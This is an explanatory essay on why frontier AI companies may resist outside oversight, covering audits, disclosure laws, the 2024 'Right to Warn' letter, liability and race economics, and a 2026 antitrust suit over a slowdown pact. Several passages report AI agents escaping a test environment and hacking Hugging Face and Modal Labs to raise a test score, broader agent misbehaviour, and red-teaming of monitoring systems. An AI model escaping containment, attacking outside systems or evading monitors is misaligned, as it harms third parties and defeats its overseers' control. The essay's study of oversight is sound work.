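# Why AI developers may resist outside oversight, and how their employees raise concerns

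## What outside oversight of AI companies means, and the claim that companies avoid it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and a few others. They know more about the dangers of their systems than outsiders do, and they largely decide who else may examine those systems. External oversight means examination or control of such a company by people it does not employ or direct, such as regulators, auditors, evaluators, courts and legislators.

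In June 2024, a group of insiders wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The word "effective" matters because oversight can mean anything from a few days of testing at the company's invitation to an order to pull a product from the market, and a company may welcome the first and fight the second.

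### Forms of oversight, from the weakest to the strongest

Voluntary testing is the form of oversight that binds a company least. The developer lets an outside organisation, called a third-party evaluator, probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems this way that developers fixed before launch. But most evaluators get only an ordinary user's access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. Those who get more usually work under confidential, one-off contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. US federal policy relies on voluntary testing. A June 2026 executive order set it up in a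 30-day window before release and, as Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), disclaimed any power to create a mandatory licence.

Incident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents behaved. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises over six days, according to METR (2026). They looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to cover only those dates. Investigators like these see far more than a tester who queries a finished product, but the company still decides whether to invite them. The Decoder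 reported that after the hack became public, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

Some US states now require AI companies to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports, and Illinois has since passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the California approach as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. The checking is the weaker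 part of this bargain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that regulators in California and New York receive summaries rather than the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent way to verify them. Ziosi and colleagues favour the design, but they also write that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

In an audit, an outside body checks whether a company meets a stated standard and reaches a judgement that other people can rely on. Brundage and colleagues say this involves both verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level the auditor relies heavily on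 what the company supplies, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. The top two levels are not yet feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level, and they wrote that auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025.

Oversight is strongest when a regulator can stop a release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require fixes, impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, and make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission. Withdrawal is the last step in a slow process. The Office prefers to begin with technical talks, and if a company offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, according to Lawfare's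 *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

The United States has no comparable statute, but its government still used export controls to stop a release. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Mythos and Fable models without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the country, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Two weeks into the ban, OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration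 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) is a hostile account by a think tank that opposes the administration, but its central complaint that outsiders cannot read the rules is hard to dismiss. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August and had still not published it by mid-October.

Overseers with more power over AI companies don't necessarily give the public more insight into the companies' models. The Commerce Department could cut off the whole public's access to a model, but the public learned little about the model from the department. METR and Redwood published 91 pages on what OpenAI's agents had done, although they had no power to compel anything.

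### Oversight inside the company

Companies also watch themselves. They employ safety teams to test models and study how to control them, and some have board committees that review the results. Most publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Insiders are well placed to do this work because they can see everything and understand the technology better than most people a government could hire.

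A company's safety teams also answer to the people who decide when to ship. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that judge whether their own product is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position. They also describe safety teams that come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose maker certified too much of its own work. Outside testing adds breadth as well as independence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that thousands of outside testers, with backgrounds unlike those of a company's staff, will find problems that a small in-house team misses.

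Events at OpenAI in 2024 show why critics doubted internal checks. By September, the company no longer had its Superalignment team, which had worked on ways to control AI systems that might outwit their supervisors. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, a statement to a US Senate subcommittee, Saunders (2024), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the team's leaders and many of its researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". In late May, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee made up of board members, its chief executive Sam Altman and some employees. The advocacy group Public Citizen said it was hard to see the committee as anything more than public relations. The committee's membership alone doesn't justify that criticism, because a committee that includes the chief executive may still do useful work, even though it is a poor check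 on him.

### What insiders know and outsiders do not

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" for cases where one party to a transaction knows much more than the other. The gap between a frontier AI developer and the public includes at least the following.

- Unreleased models. Companies put new models to work internally before they sell them, or without ever selling them. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Nobody outside can test such a model. Nor does its use produce the customer complaints, press coverage and independent studies through which trouble with a public product comes to light, as Kwon and Casper observe.
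- Failed tests. Developers usually publish a system card, a document on a new model's behaviour and risks. Public documents of this kind rarely let a reader work out the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result, according to Brundage and colleagues.
- Unreported incidents. Besides the Hugging Face attack, METR has documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major companies, The Decoder reported. Without a complete log, an outsider cannot say whether that is most of them or a small fraction.
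- How well safeguards work. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4, while OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions a developer could answer, including how long its internal models work without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it. They also describe how David Rein of METR, with Anthropic's permission, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its internal agents and found specific new vulnerabilities.

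Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a precise account of how a safeguard fails also shows people how to get around it. Developers also lack a full picture themselves, and Bommasani and colleagues think companies cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology on their own. Kwon and Casper identify a harder problem for regulators. Officials need information to know what to ask for, but they can get that information only if they already have oversight powers.

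### The "Right to Warn" letter

Employees are one way for outsiders to learn what happens inside AI companies. Thirteen people signed the letter *A Right to Warn*, published on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

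The signatories argue that advanced AI could bring enormous benefits and also serious harm, up to human extinction, as the companies themselves have acknowledged. They think scientists, policymakers and the public could guide the technology well enough to contain the risks. But companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and the signatories don't think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" (presumably arrangements like OpenAI's, in which a nonprofit board controlled a commercial business) are enough to change that. Companies also hold private information about what their systems can do, how good the protections are and how likely various harms are. In 2024 they had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and no duty to share any with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. The signatories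 therefore see current and former employees as among the few people who can hold these companies accountable until a government oversees them effectively. But confidentiality agreements stop employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the company, and whistleblower law focuses on illegal acts, while much of what worries the signatories is legal.

They asked companies to commit to four things:

1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares a person has already earned.
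2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

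Publishing confidential information is the most contentious item, though the signatories accept that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. All four requests are addressed to companies, not lawmakers. Saunders, who signed the letter, went further in the Senate three months later. He asked for mandatory third-party testing before and after deployment, with the results shared, and for an independent oversight organisation.

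The letter and the press coverage that accompanied it gave little detail about wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the one specific complaint in the coverage from Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also suggested that the signatories' agreements might have kept them from saying more, though the lack of detail is equally consistent with their having had little more to tell. The letter is best read as an argument about incentives and information, which could be right without any particular act of wrongdoing.

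OpenAI replied the same day. It said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous staff hotline and new safety committee, as Axios reported in *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also said it had held back technology until safeguards were ready, supported government regulation, and had released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, according to Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). But it warned that debate must not put its technology within reach of "bad actors". Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

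OpenAI had largely conceded the freedom to criticise after a row over its exit contracts the month before. The hotline only partly met the request for an anonymous channel. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and that some matters may reach a committee of the board. The signatories had also wanted reports to go to a regulator and an independent expert body. OpenAI's security objection to disclosing confidential information is serious, but it does not settle what an employee should do when the company has heard and ignored a warning.

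### Three claims to test

The letter contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One version of the claim is that companies have financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. The conflict of interest that Brundage and colleagues describe makes this plausible, but they also list commercial reasons to invite scrutiny, such as winning the trust of large customers, so it is an open question which incentives are stronger. A motive alone doesn't show that companies avoid oversight, so a critic also needs cases of a company refusing access, narrowing an investigation or working to weaken a law.

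The signatories also claim that companies' own governance does not fix the problem. Useful evidence would be cases where a safety team or board committee opposed a commercial decision, and what happened next. Saunders's account of the Superalignment team is such evidence, though it comes from one side of the dispute.

Last, the signatories claim that employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, as long as no government oversees the companies effectively. TIME overstated this claim by reporting that employees were "the only ones". Several governments have acquired new powers since 2024, so the claim is weaker now than it was then. It still applies because an official who receives a quarterly summary cannot tell from it what the company left out.

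## Why a company may gain or lose by admitting outside scrutiny

An outside review takes a company's money and time and leaves it more exposed, while many of the people the review protects have no connection to the company. This is the basic reason to expect AI companies to accept less scrutiny than the public would want. But scrutiny also brings benefits that a company can't easily get otherwise, above all customers' trust, so its decision depends on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

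### Harm to strangers, and damage too large to pay for

A company deciding whether to let outsiders inspect its test environment has little commercial reason to give full weight to losses that others might suffer. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction an "externality". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. OpenAI also bore some of the cost. Altman said the incident forced it to pause training.

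Liability law gives a company a reason to prevent damage to others, but only up to the amount the company can pay. The economist Steven Shavell described this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A disaster that costs ten times a company's assets is no worse for its owners than one that costs exactly its assets, so the company spends too little on preventing the largest disasters. It also has less reason to buy liability insurance, because the premiums would partly cover losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

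Shavell's earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), says that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, which is a reason to regulate safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. It also says that companies often understand their own risks better than a regulator does, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits. Both reasons apply to frontier developers. They know the most about their models, and none of them could pay for the worst outcomes they warn about, such as a pandemic started with an AI model's help. For smaller disasters, the problem is worse at a start-up than at Google, whose parent could survive a judgment that would bankrupt the start-up.

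### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an outside review would delay a new model and cost its developer $300 million. The review would also cut the chance that the model causes $100 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. Society would gain an average of $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion), before subtracting the cost of the delay.

The company, however, can lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it owns. To its owners, the same half a percentage point is worth $100 million. They would be spending $300 million to save $100 million, so they refuse. If passing the review also earns the company $250 million from customers who would otherwise have hesitated to buy, the review is worth $350 million to the owners, and they accept.

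| | Gain from the review | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million better off |
| Company that can lose at most $20 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million worse off |
| The same company, if it also earns customers' trust | $350 million | $300 million | $50 million better off |

Without the customers, the company would need to have $60 billion at stake before the review paid for itself. Even that figure assumes victims always win in court. If they could prove their case only half the time, the safety gain to a company with $20 billion would fall from $100 million to $50 million. The cost to society may be smaller than the table shows, since some of the $300 million may go to a rival that sells to the same customers in the meantime.

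The 1% figure matters most, and nobody knows the true probability. Managers who sincerely put the risk at one in a million would think the review a waste of money even if they had to pay for all the damage. Managers can therefore refuse a review because they think the risk is lower, or because they are indifferent to other people's losses.

### The cost of delay in a race

How much a company loses from a delay depends on how close its competitors are. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then researchers on the risks of advanced AI, modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. A team values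 its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s* (its probability of avoiding disaster), the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then the value of overtaking. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore better whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* (or 1, if *d*/*e* is above 1) without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability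 of disaster is 80%.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the safety level is *m*/(*ne*), again with a ceiling of 1. *n* is the number of teams and *m* is the highest capability a team can have, so a large *m* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *m* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Oddly, if the two teams can see each other's capability, the winner's average safety level falls from 0.5 to a third, the same as the leader's average advantage in capability.

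This model is crude because it has one race with one winner, and safety only slows a team down. In reality, an accident can delay a team longer than the check that would have prevented it. The model still shows why a company only weeks ahead may find a three-month review intolerable, while one with a long lead could easily absorb it. It also gives developers a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because an evaluator who publishes how capable an unreleased model is might make rivals hurry. That argument applies only to capabilities, since learning that a competitor takes good precautions gives a company no reason to cut its own.

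### Findings that become evidence, and secrets that leak

A review also leaves records. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, examine reviews in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. They warn that a review may help establish negligence in court if it shows that the company knew of a possible harm and didn't respond properly.

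This can cancel out a review's benefit to the company entirely. In the example, suppose victims would win half the time without the reviewers' report and every time with it. Before the review, the company expects to pay $100 million on average, which is 1% of half of $20 billion. The review halves the danger, but the company still expects to pay $100 million, which is 0.5% of the full $20 billion.

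Companies can reduce this exposure by hiring a law firm as the reviewer, since attorney-client privilege can keep the findings out of court in many jurisdictions. However, Homewood and colleagues doubt that law firms have the technical knowledge to assess frontier AI, and a confidential report does little to reassure the public.

Reviewers may also see things that competitors and spies would like to have, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or unwritten knowledge of how to train one. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In their best-known example, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to break into the cloud storage of the bank Capital One. Banks and cloud companies still routinely let in private reviewers,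 but they log every file a reviewer opens, keep documents in supervised rooms and split the work so that no one person sees everything. Homewood and colleagues think that the security benefits of reviews may outweigh the risks, since reviewers also find weaknesses. The risk of leaks is therefore a better reason to set conditions on access than to refuse it altogether.

Secrecy has stopped legitimate scrutiny before. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes courts that refused to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that had produced evidence against them. Both the developers' commercial interest in secrecy and the defendants' need to check the evidence were genuine.

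Reviews also take up managers' and lawyers' time, and a reviewer may wrongly conclude that a company has broken its own rules.

### Investors and planned share sales

Developers need enormous sums from investors, who are paying for expected growth. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the story that investors tell about AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while telling investors that it could compete for a market worth $30 trillion. Bad news from a reviewer is especially costly when a company is about to sell shares. A finding that delays one model by three months might make investors doubt years of expected growth, which would immediately lower the share price. Many employees also hold shares, which gives them some of the same reasons to stay silent.

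Selling shares to the public also exposes a company to oversight that private companies largely escape. US securities law requires public companies to disclose material risks and lets investors sue companies that mislead them. Investors who fear a disaster may also want an outside check, so a planned sale may encourage openness as well as secrecy. Karpf's evidence shows that Anthropic has a large financial interest in how outsiders see it, but not that this interest has changed what Anthropic lets them inspect.

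### Reasons to welcome scrutiny

The most direct reason for a company to admit outside scrutiny is to reassure customers. A hospital or bank that sends sensitive data through a model can see very little of how the developer runs it, and may not believe assurances from the developer's own staff. Homewood and colleagues expect that outside reviews would reassure such customers, and that a company that sought reviews early might build a stronger reputation over time. They report that Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews by 2025. Managers and board members can also learn about their own company from reviews, because staff sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

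An insurer that covers AI accidents needs some idea of how likely they are. It could charge less to a company that lets an inspector in, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. This incentive is weakest for catastrophes, where it would be most useful, because a company that couldn't pay for one has little reason to insure against it, as Shavell's argument implies.

Openness may also help with hiring. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, so the people developers compete to hire include many who worry about safety. The petition doesn't show whether those people choose an employer based on how it treats outside evaluators.

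A review that could prove a company negligent can also help the company defend itself in court. If the illustrative company fixes everything the reviewers find, and its record of doing so cuts the victims' chance of winning from a half to a quarter, its expected payout drops from $100 million to $25 million. A company therefore has a legal reason to invite reviewers if it means to act on their findings, and to keep them out if it expects to ignore them.

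Finally, a company may want scrutiny because its rivals would have to undergo it too. Some of the costs of a review are the same for companies of any size, and Homewood and colleagues say small developers may be unable to afford them. A large company could therefore gain from a mandatory rule even though complying costs it money. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments move too slowly for a technology advancing this fast, and proposed mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The rule could still be a good one even if that were the motive. Whether small developers would have to comply matters more, and the California law that already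 covers Anthropic applies only to large developers.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument suggesting that customers could force companies to be open without help from the law. Suppose the quality of developers' safeguards ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and each company knows its own score and can prove it for free. If every company stays silent, customers assume the average, 50. Any company above 50 then gains by proving its score. Customers then know the silent companies are all below 50 and lower their guess to 25, so companies between 25 and 50 now gain by proving their scores too. This process, which economists call "unravelling", repeats until only the worst company has no reason to speak, and customers assume that any silent company has the lowest possible score.

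It depends on several conditions, and frontier AI meets few of them. One is that proof must be free or nearly free. Suppose each point on the scale is worth $1 million to a company and proving a score costs $20 million. Then every company below 40 stays silent. Customers value each silent company at the group's average, $20 million, and a company at exactly 40 would be left with the same amount after paying for proof. An AI developer that proves its score also faces delay, possible leaks and the creation of evidence for future lawsuits.

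The audience must also be able to check what a company discloses, and system cards seldom give enough detail for that. It must also know that the company has something to disclose. From outside, a developer that never ran a test looks much the same as one that ran it and hid the result, which gives developers a reason not to test too thoroughly. And people must agree on which results are good. A high score on a hacking test alarms a regulator but may persuade a security company to buy the model.

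Even when all of this holds, people may not infer that silence means bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of the silence and guessed too high.

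AI breaks the last condition most seriously. Customers push companies to disclose dangers to customers, but if the danger is to somebody else, a buyer may correctly interpret a company's silence as bad news and still buy the product. So outsiders can learn something when a company lacks a cheap, standard certificate that most of its competitors hold, but they can't infer much from its silence about tests on an unreleased model.

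### Why a company that wants to slow down may not do so alone

In September 2026, several leaders of frontier companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Axios reported that Altman had already told reporters that pacing was "in everyone's interest". The same companies kept competing, which was not necessarily hypocritical.

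Suppose two companies can each race or slow down, with a made-up score for each outcome. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. This is called the "prisoner's dilemma", and a company can't change the scores by sincerely arguing for a slowdown.

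The scores may be wrong, though. A chief executive who really fears a disaster might put racing alone at 2.5 instead of 4. That company would slow down if it were confident that the other would too, and race otherwise. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and it fits Amodei's and Altman's statements better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In that case, the companies lack a way to check on each other.

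Homewood and colleagues note that outside compliance reviews give each developer evidence about its competitors' precautions. They add that this evidence is especially valuable because some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, partly define acceptable risk by what their competitors have released. Companies that would each lose by submitting to review alone may therefore all gain if they all submit. Foreign rivals complicate this, because American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

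### The antitrust lawsuit and the dispute over an exemption

Competitors in the United States can't simply agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and a deal between rivals to improve their products more slowly looks like such an agreement.

Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay, which suggested that the government mediate talks between companies, "or at least enable" them, and issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably on the day it appeared, 12 September. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption. On 15 September OpenAI's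 policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, so that subscribers get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and a court order for the companies to stop.

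The plaintiffs' case rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". According to Stan, they treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. The Associated Press reported that they don't allege the safety concerns are fake, and don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or even for an exemption.

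The public statements are much better evidence that several executives think the industry should slow down than that their companies agreed to do it. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does, but companies can work together on safety without fixing the pace of their releases. Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to say less in public about coordination, just as the fear of negligence claims gives them a reason to keep fewer written records about risk.

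Officials in the Trump administration have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out while the exemption freed existing companies from competing with one another. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of the industry outside government also objected. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

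The two sides don't always mean the same thing by an exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let companies carry out a coordinated slowdown. Letting engineers at rival companies warn each other about a newly discovered way for agents to escape would hardly affect competition, but letting their executives agree on release dates would affect it a great deal. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had worked on a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in the year, before the essay appeared.

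The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to a question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several pointed to existing procedures that let a company describe a plan to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and ask whether the agency would object. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that current law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

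One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the Court rejected that defence. The precedent is a serious obstacle for AI companies that want to agree among themselves to slow down. It wouldn't stop a government from requiring them to do so. One of the experts who opposed an exemption recommended regulating AI in advance instead.

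### Telling self-interest from sincere doubt

A company that turns down a review may be protecting its profits, or it may sincerely believe that this particular review would leak secrets, measure the wrong thing or cause delay for no benefit. The refusal looks the same either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the company will do next.

The most useful way to judge a company's objection to scrutiny is to see whether it offers outsiders another way to learn the same thing. Managers worried about leaks should be willing to let an inspector work on their premises under supervision, with every file logged. If they reject that too, or raise a new objection each time someone answers the last one, leaks were probably not their main concern. Managers who think a test is badly designed should be able to describe a better one and say, before anyone runs it, which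 results would make them delay a release.

Whether a company's position changes with its fortunes is also evidence of its sincerity. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a slowdown could preserve its lead. The call would be more convincing if Anthropic repeated it after falling behind. Steps that a company takes alone are stronger evidence than laws it recommends, because they burden the company and not its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out both principles for legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists outside auditing and evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the company among the principles. Such evaluators could find things that embarrass Anthropic, so a fair test of its sincerity is whether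 it gives them free access before a law requires it and lets them publish what they find.

None of these tests is conclusive, because a decision can have more than one motive. A manager may sincerely believe an argument that also saves the company $300 million, and may have looked less hard for its flaws because of the savings. The best evidence would be the messages managers wrote to each other when they made the decision, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court orders their release or an employee discloses them.

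## How companies set the terms for outside evaluators

A company that allows outside evaluations still controls most of what the evaluators can learn. It chooses the evaluators, the model versions they test, the records they read, how long they have and which questions they may answer, and it usually has a say in what they publish. Most of these terms have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting trade secrets, but they can also keep embarrassing findings out of a report. The terms are therefore better evidence of a company's openness than its decision to allow an evaluation.

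### Choosing the evaluators and the models they test

Evaluators who need private access have to wait for a company to invite them. In its answers for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the US and UK government institutes had tested its o3 model, along with outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. A company can also vet individual evaluators. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to assess OpenAI's safety tests from inside the company for six weeks from early December 2026. OpenAI must first approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Screening makes sense for people who will handle secrets, but a company could also secure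 an easy review by inviting only friendly reviewers, and the public wouldn't know whom it had turned away.

The version of the model that evaluators test also matters, because the versions a developer saves during training, called checkpoints, may behave differently from one another. OpenAI gave the o3 testers early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and that outside teams apply their own methods.

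Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release still come too late. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a new model internally, often long before the public gets it. Many also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which testing the model alone can't reveal. Apollo wants to do this deeper evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The paper's main example is still a good one, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so there would have been no pre-release test.

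### OpenAI's approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol took place under an ordinary confidentiality agreement. OpenAI provided the final version of the model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without some of its usual safeguards). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, and received updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier risk study. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before publication.

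METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review would look only for confidential information. METR says the review didn't lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone, and that it could freely publish anything based on public information alone. But the contract gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* likewise says that METR has not intended to claim that it has audited anything.

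There is no sign that OpenAI used its right to block a conclusion in this case, but it had little reason to. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A company's restraint is harder to judge when the evaluator has nothing alarming to publish.

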